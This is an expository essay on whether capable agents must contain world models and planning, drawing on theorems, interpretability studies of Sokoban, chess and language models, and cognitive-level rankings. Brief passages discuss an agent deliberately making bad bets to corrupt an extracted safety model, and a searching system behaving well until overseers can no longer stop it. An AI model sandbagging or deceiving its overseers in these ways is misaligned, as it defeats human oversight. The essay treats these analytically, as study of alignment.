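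A sensible agent bets "yes" on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%, so yes-or-no bets don't reveal exact probabilities. Nayebi instead lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As that chance rises, the agent eventually switches to the lottery, and the switching point reveals its estimate of the event's probability. The lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam measured the value of Bangkok in the same way. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15.

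Even perfect betting doesn't show that an agent knows what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose two roads to the airport are each open on half of all days, and a traveller takes the northern road one morning and finds it closed. The southern road would also have been closed if snow always closes both roads together, but open if the authorities always close one for repair and keep the other open. Each choice has a 1/2 probability of success in both cases, so the transition table is the same. Nayebi concludes that competence at these goals does show that an agent knows what would happen if it took an action.

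These results all depend on which tasks we test. As Nayebi points out, no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish between situations if its goals never require it to.

### How much competence this takes

This matters for the traveller who reaches the airport within two steps 86% of the time. The best plan starts by rail, and if the other numbers in the table stayed the same, it would still do so with a more reliable road, as long as the road worked less than about 65% of the time. From the traveller's choice, we can infer only that the road is below this threshold, and even that requires knowing how reliable the railway is. Ordinary trips to other places would add a few more inequalities of this kind. To recover the whole table, we would need the traveller to be good at strange tasks as well, such as taking the road from Home fifty times and reaching the airport at most 24 times.

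The proof needs only a small part of all possible goals, but still a large number of them. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries, there are 2,000 transitions to test and about 50 bets for each, which makes about 100,000 goals, all of depth 101.

Keeping regret low at such depths is also hard because small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent makes the right bets but has a 1% chance of spoiling each try. It gets through 50 tries without an error only 61% of the time, so its regret is about 0.39. To keep its regret below 0.1, it would have to spoil no more than about one try in 500.

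This weakens one of the more striking conclusions of Richens and colleagues, that an agent with a high failure rate must still have a very accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals. The conclusion holds if the agent's regret stays the same as goals get longer. But if the agent spoils 1% of tries, its regret rises as goals get longer, and the guarantee eventually gets worse. When the true probability is 50%, the limit on the error is 0.09 after 50 tries, reaches its lowest value of about 0.08 at 100 and rises to 0.28 at 500. At 1,000 tries, there is no useful limit. The agent's opening bets may still reveal the right probabilities, as they did in the experiment, but its success rate no longer guarantees that they will.

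*World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the view that general agents can't perform equally well at everything. It certifies one transition at a time, using goals that isolate that transition from the rest of the environment, and doesn't require the agent to be competent at all goals. It also treats very good performance on short goals as better evidence than mediocre performance on long ones. This approach seems more realistic, since actual systems usually know some parts of their environment well and others hardly at all. The resulting model covers only the transitions on which the agent has shown competence.

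### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or "knows" its contents in any deeper sense.

A lookup table can contain a world model without predicting anything itself. Suppose a programmer calculates the best opening move for each of the 100,000 bets and stores the answers, along with simple rules for returning to the right state after each try. An observer could recover all the transition probabilities from the stored answers and use them to predict the results of actions, so the table contains a world model by the definition used here. But the programmer did the predicting when filling in the table.

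The table is a weaker objection to the theorem than it may seem, because anyone who tried to shrink the table would end up writing down a recognizable world model. For each transition, the 50 answers are all "more than *k*" up to some point and all "at most *k*" after it. The obvious way to compress them is to store only the point where they switch, and that point divided by 50 estimates the transition probability.

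The argument is stronger for an agent that can handle goals it wasn't prepared for. Cifuentes counts around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ goals of depth 5 in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, even if each goal has at most two alternatives. No computer could store an answer for each. An agent that does well at all of them must work out most of its answers from something much smaller, and the transition probabilities are the obvious candidate. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that a very general agent uses its model. The agent might instead use a collection of shortcuts that happen to agree with the model.

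For the same reason, the theorem doesn't settle how engineers should build agents. Richens and colleagues argue that it removes a key motivation for model-free training, since a general agent will have to learn a world model anyway. But model-free training might still be the easiest way to learn one. Brooks's robots had no central model, and their knowledge was spread over many small circuits that each produced some behavior. If such a robot became good at enough long goals, the theorem would imply that its circuits together contained a world model, but no single circuit would have to look like a map. So the theorem contradicts Brooks about what information a general agent must have, but not about how the agent should be organized.

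The gap matters for safety too. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them to check the agents' plans, especially in areas humans don't understand well. They point out that the extracted model should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is when we would need it most. But the method works only if the agent tries to win its bets, because an agent that deliberately made bad ones would give us a false model. And because rare events hardly affect the bets, the model could leave out rare accidents that a safety check is supposed to find.

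## Planning with a model and acting by learned response

Suppose three programs play a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first program looks up its move in a table that lists one for every size of pile. The second divides the number of matches by four and takes the remainder, or one match if there is no remainder. The third works through every way the game could continue and picks a move that wins against any reply. From a pile of 22, the game can continue in 410,744 ways. All three programs take two matches from that pile and go on to win.

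Their moves are identical, so they score the same on every measure based on results in this game. If the rules change so that whoever takes the last match loses, the right move from 22 is to take one. The searching program finds this move as soon as someone corrects the line of its model that defines winning. The other two still take two matches, and a good opponent beats them.

Whether the three programs are equally smart depends on whether we count only what a system does now or also what it would do if things changed. *Behavior versus structure* argues that what a system would do if things changed matters more for safety. A system that behaves like an agent on the inputs we have tested may not do so on new ones, but a system with the internal structure of an agent will.

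### Giant lookup tables

A table with a row for every possible situation can copy the behavior of any system, but the number of rows doubles with each yes-or-no observation added. A table that chooses an action after 10 such observations needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. After 100 observations it needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A machine that filled in a billion rows per second would take 40 trillion years to finish, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

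Any real system that responds well to 100 observations must therefore be much smaller than its table. This is possible only if the table has a pattern that most tables lack. For example, with 10 yes-or-no observations and a yes-or-no action, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, because each of the 1,024 rows can contain either answer. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one table in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, can be produced by a program that short.

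But the regularity may have nothing to do with planning. If the best action is always the one that most of the 100 observations recommend, a 7-bit counter can replace all 10³⁰ rows. Altair gives another example in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps to the left-hand wall will reach the end without a map or any thought about where a turn leads. A compact system can't be a giant table, then, but it may still use a good rule of thumb instead of planning. In the match game, the remainder rule is even shorter than the search program.

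One response is to look for the planning in the table's past. A table filled in at random would almost certainly play badly, so some process must have found the moves in a good one. When Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, he allowed the architecture to be in the system's causal history. For example, a digger wasp may repeat the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, but that routine is the result of natural selection among many routines in its ancestors. Counting this history makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, because we usually want to know whether the wasp itself could find a way around a new obstacle, and we can't learn that from its ancestry.

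### Selection, control and maps

Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. In *selection*, a process can try any option, gets feedback on each one and is committed only to its final choice. For example, an engineer might test thousands of wing designs in a simulator and build the best. In *control*, a process gets a single run, in which every action counts and changes which actions are available later. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly ten routes and keep the best.

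This partly explains why baselines are hard to choose. The engineer picks from a definite list of wing designs, so we can compare that choice with a random design from the list. The missile takes only one path, so someone has to decide which other paths it could have taken and what an unguided missile would have done.

A chess engine is a controller during a game, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among many continuations that it can try and discard. We can therefore judge it by how many games it wins or by how well it picks the best options according to its own evaluations. If those evaluations are wrong, it can do well on the second measure and still lose games. Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a powerful one. He also thinks that controllers become agent-like somewhere before they include a search.

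He tried several ways to make the distinction precise and found counterexamples to each. Gradient descent often works with noisy estimates and still counts as selection, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still counts as control, so perfect feedback doesn't define selection. It works better to ask whether only the final result matters or every result along the way. But by that test natural selection, which he considers an obvious case of selection, looks more like control, since each organism actually lives or dies.

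In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), Wentworth proposes asking whether the options being searched are in the world or in a map of it. Suppose we have 1,000 rocks and want the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. To search in the world, we compare each rock with the reference on a balance and, if it isn't too heavy, with the best rock so far. This takes up to 1,999 weighings. To search in a map, we weigh the reference and each rock once on a scale, write the results in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers. This takes 1,001 weighings.

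The spreadsheet's main advantage comes with later tasks. For nine more reference weights, the balance could need almost 18,000 more weighings, while the spreadsheet needs only nine. We can even make the spreadsheet before we know the task, which recalls Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem. The balance needs fewer assumptions, though. A drifting scale, a typing error or a mislabeled rock can make the spreadsheet wrong without affecting the balance.

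| System | Selection or control | Where it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | control | in the world |
| Tree | control | in the world |
| Natural selection | selection | in the world |
| Chess engine | control, with selection inside | in a map |
| Traveller comparing routes | control, with selection inside | in a map |

Some of Wentworth's readers doubted that the two methods differ in kind. A map is also a physical object, so the methods differ only in where they store information. One reader mentioned Dennett's view that a thermostat's goal is so abstract that, if we connected it to a water tank, it would regulate the water level instead. By that reasoning, the thermostat searches in a map that leaves out almost everything. The same reader pointed out that a map helps only if it contains the right information, so a spreadsheet of rock weights wouldn't help someone find the most beautiful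 rock.

These are good reasons to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. We can still use it to predict that a system with a richer map can take on more new tasks without starting again.

### Habits and goals

Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. A *model-based* learner estimates what each action leads to and uses these estimates to choose what to do. A *model-free* learner learns directly from experience which actions tend to lead to reward, without predicting their other effects.

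Suppose two travellers have made the two-step journey to the airport many times. Both know that starting by rail works 86% of the time and starting by road works 75% of the time. One morning, they hear on the radio that no trains are running from the station to the airport. The model-based traveller sets the probability of catching a train there to zero, calculates that starting by rail now works only 5% of the time, and takes the road. The model-free traveller has only the two stored success rates, which the announcement doesn't change, so he still starts by rail. If each failure lowers the stored rate for rail by 1% of its value, he has to miss 14 flights before it falls below the rate for road.

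The model-free traveller's one advantage is that he can choose instantly. Most people use both methods. Someone who commutes from the same station may get on the usual train to the office on the day of a flight, even though they know where it goes.

Psychologists call these two kinds of behavior *goal-directed* and *habitual*, and use *outcome devaluation* to tell them apart. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic example in 1981. Rats pressed a lever to get one type of food, while a second type arrived whether they pressed or not. Then, with the lever out of reach, the experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer produced food.

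The lever must not deliver food during the test, because a rat that tasted the spoiled food after pressing could learn from that to press less, as a model-free learner can. Without food, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. Rats pressed less when the experimenters had spoiled the food from the lever than when they had spoiled the free food, so their pressing depended on what they expected to get.

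Adams later found that this depends on practice. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less when the food lost its value, but after 500 they kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. The same shift has been harder to show in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through extended practice.

Devaluation is a practical version of the counterfactual test for agents in "Discovering Agents", and the rule change in the match game works the same way. Passing a devaluation test shows only that the action depends on the expected result, not that the animal looked many steps ahead. A lookup table could also pass if its maker had included rows for spoiled food, but it can't pass tests that its maker didn't foresee.

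### Internal search as a definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. *Selection vs Control* quotes this definition. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a definition for *mesa-optimizers*, which are trained systems that optimize for their own objectives, and these might differ from the objective the engineers used in training.

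The definition meets Filan's demand for a test of the system's internal workings. It excludes the bottle cap, which doesn't search for anything, and distinguishes the third match-playing program from the others, because only the third searches.

Demski objects that defining an optimizer as something that compares options also excludes much more powerful things. A plant achieves complicated results in a changing environment without any explicit target. A guided missile might represent its target, model the target's movements and calculate its course from a formula without ever comparing options. It would then have a goal and a world model but still not count as an optimizer.

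He thinks the two kinds of system could fail in different ways. A system that searches might work out that it should behave well until its overseers can no longer stop it. A system without search wouldn't plan such a betrayal, but it could still push hard towards something nobody wanted. Looking for internal search is therefore useful if we are worried about deliberate deception, but a system without it isn't necessarily weak or safe.

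### The agent structure problem

If we can't look inside a system, we would like to infer its structure from its success. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* is about whether systems that behave like agents must also have an agent's internal structure, which is usually taken to involve search. Altair's version of this structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to pick the preferred result.

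Altair suggests approaching the problem with a series of filters:

1. Take a large class of policies and a varied class of environments.
2. Run every policy in every environment for a certain time, and measure its overall performance.
3. Discard the policies that perform badly.
4. Discard the policies whose descriptions are too long, which removes the giant tables.

He expects the remaining policies to become more agent-like as the running time grows, the required performance rises and the permitted length shrinks. Ideally, a theorem would establish the least agent structure a network could have, based on its number of parameters, running time and performance.

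This is a plan for a conjecture, and Altair says he hasn't defined most of its terms. He suggests never setting the limit on policy length below the length of a real agent, because no policy performs well if the limit is too short. If the environments are too simple, something like the left-hand rule wins. In the match game, for example, a strict length limit would keep the remainder rule and discard the program that plans. To favor the planner, we would have to include many games that have no short formula.

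Instead of limiting length, one can keep adding environments. Eventually some situations will have no row in a finite table, though an agent may still be able to handle them.

The theorems proved since 2024 concern the world model and establish almost nothing about the planning module. Harwood and colleagues state that their result implies nothing about the form a model takes. Nayebi proves somewhat more about structure. If an agent's tasks fall into separate blocks, its information must be modular in a corresponding way. If the tasks mix several regimes, its internal state must track which regime it is in. Any two agents that have almost no regret and store no more than they need must also draw the same distinctions between situations, though they may encode them differently. These results concern what an agent must keep track of. Whether it must also compare plans is still open, so the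 best evidence comes from looking inside particular networks.

### Planning in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play on 8×8 boards with four boxes. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure, but it has a memory laid out like the board, which it updates three times before each move.

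To find out whether the network plans, Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers used to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One type of probe used the 32 numbers that the network stores for a single square to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

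The routes also got better with time. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, giving it 15 extra updates, the probes' predictions steadily improved. In some examples, the network formed a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. It seemed to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

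The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the network's plan. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short route, so they edited its memory to represent the long one instead. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route after edits to its last layer.

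| Edit | Directions taken from trained probes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the network acts on the information it contains about its future moves. During training, this information also appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to solve more levels when given extra time.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on individual examples. The network's design also suits the task unusually well, with one patch of memory for each square and repeated updates. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

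### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 15 layers, takes one position as input and suggests a move after a single pass.

Most positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers chose hard ones. They started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not, and kept 22,500. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it, and White checkmates with a rook. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should matter before anyone has moved.

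To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activity for one square into the run on the real position. Copying the tenth-layer activity for the third move's landing square had the same average effect as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

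They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, could lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. This happened in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the best third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

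These results show that the network uses information about later moves in at least some positions, but not that it compares many lines of play, as a search would. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up, found signs that the network processes moves up to seven steps ahead and considers more than one line, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position.

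Leela's network doesn't always act on what its look-ahead finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network favors the right move partway through its layers and then drops it. The look-ahead still operates in these cases, but learned preferences for other kinds of move override it.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games in which the engine Stockfish had rated the legal moves. The network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without explicitly searching later positions. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

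The result shows that we can't infer an explicit search from strong play, but it doesn't show that grandmaster chess requires no planning. Stockfish searched to produce the ratings, so planning went into the network's training, and as with Hex, training can take the place of search during play. The network may also look ahead internally, as Leela's network does. According to Jenner and colleagues, Leela's network is at least as strong.

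### Planning in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used rhyming couplets to test whether a language model, which writes one word or word fragment at a time, plans beyond the next one. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit", and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

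This is planning in a modest sense, since the model picks an ending and then writes towards it. The plan covers only one line, and this example doesn't show whether models compare long sequences of actions in the same way.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) argues that today's language models generally don't pursue goals ruthlessly, although in 2019 its author would have expected any system this capable to do so. The essay suggests that this is because a model stores a vast number of short procedures, each limited by the model's number of layers, and combines them as needed. As evidence, it notes that models often respond to a hard problem by trying one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to devise a new one.

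Readers objected that people also rely mostly on rules of thumb, yet nobody concludes that people can't plan. They also argued that enough simple procedures can be combined into any program, just as logic gates can be combined into a computer. The essay treats each written word as a bottleneck that passes on only about 10 bits, but readers replied that a model can also use its internal activity from earlier words. And a model that reasons in writing can propose a plan, notice a problem and revise it, even if no single step involves a search. The essay concedes that it hasn't worked out what such reasoning implies, which is a large gap because the most capable models depend on it.

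*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the bolder claim that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. This predicts that models' performance should drop more than people's when a task is rare. The suggested test is "chmess", chess with slightly different rules. It resembles the rule change in the match game, and it's a good test because a system that has only memorized responses should do much worse than at ordinary chess, while one that can work out the consequences of the new rules should adapt.

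Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is hard to reconcile with the theory that the model is a literal lookup table, since nobody had found a counterexample for it to copy. Defenders of the theory could reply that the training data contained similar constructions, but unless they specify in advance what counts as "sufficiently similar", they could explain any success that way.

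## Ways of ranking minds by cognitive level

The three match-playing programs rank equally by results, but the one that searches ranks highest by method. Researchers have based such ranks, called *cognitive levels*, on how a system chooses its actions, how well it performs compared with others, and how much of the world it can model.

### Feedback and prediction

One of the earliest rankings by kind of process came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. This work led to a general classification of behavior, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) published in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They looked only at what goes into a system and what comes out, and drew four distinctions:

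1. Behavior is active if the system supplies the energy for it. A soaring bird is passive because the air carries it.
2. Active behavior is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because it never arrives anywhere.
3. Purposeful behavior uses feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for this.
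4. Feedback behavior is predictive if the system acts on where the goal is going to be. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place the mouse is heading for.

Prediction also comes in orders, depending on how many paths the system must foresee. The cat's prediction is first-order because it foresees only the mouse's path. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction because the thrower must foresee both the target's path and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that rats and dogs probably couldn't manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates people from other mammals.

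A higher class doesn't guarantee better performance. The frog catches flies without any feedback during its strike. If a machine with feedback overshoots its target and then overcorrects, its swings can grow until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water because their hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth.

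They also admitted that each distinction picks out one feature arbitrarily and that many independent classifications are possible. For example, one could sort systems by whether their output is proportional to their input. They preferred their own scheme because it brings out purpose and prediction and applies equally to animals and machines.

### Dennett's tower

Dennett's ranking, from the 1990s, depends on how a creature finds good behavior. He holds that all such improvement comes from generating options and testing them, and he distinguishes four kinds of creature by how the testing happens:

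- *Darwinian* creatures adapt only through natural selection, which tests their inherited behavior over generations.
- *Skinnerian* creatures try actions during their lives and repeat the ones that work.
- *Popperian* creatures test actions in their heads and carry out only the promising ones.
- *Gregorian* creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have already tested.

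In these terms, the model-free traveller who keeps going to the station is Skinnerian, and the one who recalculates after hearing the radio is Popperian.

In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) asks whether these levels form a tower, in which each ability evolves only in creatures that already have the one below. He adds a level between the Darwinian and the Skinnerian. *Humean* creatures can learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, but they don't learn from the results of their own actions. Strengthening the connections between neurons that fire together is enough for this kind of learning, whereas learning from reward also requires some way to register an action's results and change future behavior accordingly.

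The lower part of the tower fits what biologists have found. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 survey of learning in invertebrates. Humean learning appears in nearly all the major groups of animals with a left and a right side, including a worm with only 302 neurons. Skinnerian learning, which is learning from reward, appears in far fewer groups. Bees and crickets can do both, but the survey lists only Humean learning for wasps and spiders. Taken at face value, this means every Skinnerian creature is also Humean, but not the reverse.

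There are reasons not to take it quite at face value. It's hard to show that an animal can't learn something, and failed experiments often go unpublished. The two kinds of learning are also hard to tell apart, because an animal that presses a lever for food may have learned that the experience of pressing predicts food.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that above the Skinnerian level of the tower, cognition can develop along separate paths. One path leads to abstraction. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to new sizes, even when the object most like the one they used to choose is now the smaller. Another path leads to an understanding of causes. An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch might realize that it could shake the branch too. In an experiment based on this idea, two-year-old children solved the problem this way, but New Caledonian crows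 did not. An animal might go far along either path without the other. Social learning doesn't require Popperian abilities either, since it is more widespread than they are.

Dennett sometimes counted a creature as Popperian if it used any information to filter its actions before trying them, a standard that would include fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that Humean learning would then be enough to qualify. The objection seems right, because testing an action's consequences internally is what made the Popperian level distinctive.

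Machines don't even follow the order of the tower's lower levels. Deep Blue tested moves internally but didn't learn from reward during a game, so it was Popperian without being Skinnerian or Humean. Today's language models typically learn first to predict text that people wrote, and only later from rewards for successful actions, so they absorb what other minds have discovered before they learn from their own mistakes. The tower may describe the order in which some abilities evolved in animals, but engineers can build them in a different order.

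### The digger wasp

The standard example near the bottom of such rankings is a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The wasp paralyzes a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes back out for the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, she repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

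*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result. But Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and each time she dropped the extra visit after four to seven repeats. Cognitive scientists took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his apparent source described it immediately after Fabre's.

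In the largest test that Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each.

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all 15 times | 12 |
| Broke the loop and took the prey in | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

Some wasps do get stuck in the endless loop, but this isn't typical. Repeating the burrow visit may also be less stupid than it looks. Some wasps use the visit to turn around inside the burrow so that they come out facing their prey, and Brockmann thought that repeating it was almost certainly an adaptation to prey getting stuck on the way in. Caterpillars also slide away from the entrance naturally on sandy slopes. Walter Teschner watched one wasp lose her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle, pulled it above the hole and held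 it in place with her legs while she turned.

Another wasp species keeps several nests at different stages. When the wasp inspects a nest, the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left determine how much food she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. Gerard Baerends showed this by changing the contents of artificial nests. The wasp must therefore store information and use it later, which is the kind of memory that Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem requires.

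One laboratory experiment is poor evidence of an animal's cognitive level, especially when the result varies from colony to colony. These results also don't show that wasps compare plans.

### Ability compared with people

The wiki entry *relative ability* sets out Yudkowsky's scale, which ranks a system's performance in one domain against that of the people who build or operate it, regardless of how the system works.

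| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing its operators can't | chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | weaker, but with some surprising moves | chess programs in 1986 |
| Par-human | wins some and loses some | chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | as good as exceptional people | chess programs just before 1996 |
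| Superhuman | always wins | chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | human advice no longer helps | chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | far beyond people, perhaps in ways they don't understand | first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | perfect | checkers programs in 2007 |

"Efficient" has a precise meaning here, unrelated to the use of resources in Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence. It describes a system relative to a particular observer in a particular domain, and it has two parts:

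- *Epistemic efficiency*: the observer can't predict in which direction the system's estimates will be wrong.
- *Instrumental efficiency*: the system's strategy achieves at least as much expected utility, by the system's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

An efficient system can still make mistakes. Its estimate of the number of atoms in a star will be off, but we can't say in advance whether it will be too high or too low. Roughly the same is true of short-term prices in a busy stock market for most people. Companies generally aren't efficient in this sense, since outsiders can often see a company's mistake years before the company corrects it.

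A chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that he has missed something. Similarly, if someone predicts that an efficient AI will pursue its goal in a certain way, and we can see a way that seems better, then either the prediction is wrong or we have misjudged one of the two plans.

We can say that a system falls short of efficiency only if the strategy we would replace its own with really is better, and the wasp shows how easily an observer can misjudge this. Dragging the cricket straight in is probably an improvement while an experimenter keeps moving the cricket, but someone who proposed it as a general rule would have overlooked the times when prey gets stuck.

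The levels don't always come in the same order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an optimal player of that game isn't superhuman. A program could be strong enough to shock the best human players and still have odd weaknesses they can spot, which would make it strongly superhuman but not efficient. One critic doubted that much changes when a system becomes at least as good as people in every respect, because a system that is better in only some respects can already be valuable or dangerous.

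### Agents that we can't see through

In *Vingean Agency* (2022), Demski treats agency as relative to an observer. In his example, Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob can't predict her actions, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. The passenger on the way to the airport was in the same position. Demski names this kind of agency after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict someone smarter than oneself.

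Bob needs to know what Alice wants, but he doesn't need a separate account of what she believes. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. If Bob learns enough to predict each of her moves, her Vingean agency disappears, even though she hasn't changed. Demski knows how ants find the food in his house, so they have very little Vingean agency to him, but they have more to someone who knows only that food left out attracts ants.

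He suggests that Yudkowsky's optimization power is one way to formalize this idea, while Flint's definition belongs at the other extreme, where we know the whole system and can predict its path. *Relative Abstracted Agency* describes a similar spectrum of methods for predicting a system, from relying mostly on its goals to simulating it.

One reader wasn't puzzled that agency disappears under close inspection. The density of gases explains why a balloon rises, the reader argued, and density is still a good concept even though we could do without it if we could track every molecule. Demski replied that the problem is the standard theory of expected utility, which describes agents from the viewpoint of someone who already knows all their decisions and so leaves out the uncertainty that makes it useful to think of something as an agent.

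Vingean agency may also explain the appeal of the *Sphex* story. Keijzer suggests that the wasp stops seeming like an agent once the experimenter controls her completely. He cites a 2003 study in which displays that normally seem alive to viewers no longer did when the viewers controlled them.

A drawback of this ranking is that a mind's rank depends on how well the observer can predict it. Fabre's wasps dropped in rank when he learned to predict them, and Teschner's wasp rose when it surprised him. But for some purposes this dependence is useful. People who supervise an AI need to know whether they can foresee its actions or only its results.

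### How much of the world a system models

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, rank world models by what they can be used for. They distinguish three levels:

- A *predictor* (level 1) forecasts the next step, with no guarantee that a long chain of forecasts will make sense.
- A *simulator* (level 2) predicts the results of a whole sequence of actions well enough to base decisions on them.
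- An *evolver* (level 3) also revises its own model when the evidence shows that the model keeps failing.

A simulator's predictions must remain usable over many steps, respond sensibly to a change of action, and obey the laws of the domain, such as gravity or the rules of a computer program. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, it might generate a smooth and plausible future that is the same whatever the agent does.

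To reach level 3, a system must trace a mistake to a cause, save the remedy in a reusable form, and test it before relying on it. Correcting a mistake during one task and then forgetting the correction isn't enough.

Each of these levels builds on the one below, but only because Chu and colleagues define them that way, with simulation consisting of repeated prediction and revision using simulation. A system has no fixed rank among the levels. An agent may produce text one fragment at a time at level 1, move to level 2 to compare plans, and reach level 3 only when replanning no longer helps. It may also model software better than it models physical objects or people. A high level doesn't make a system an agent, since a weather simulator can reach level 2 without choosing any actions.

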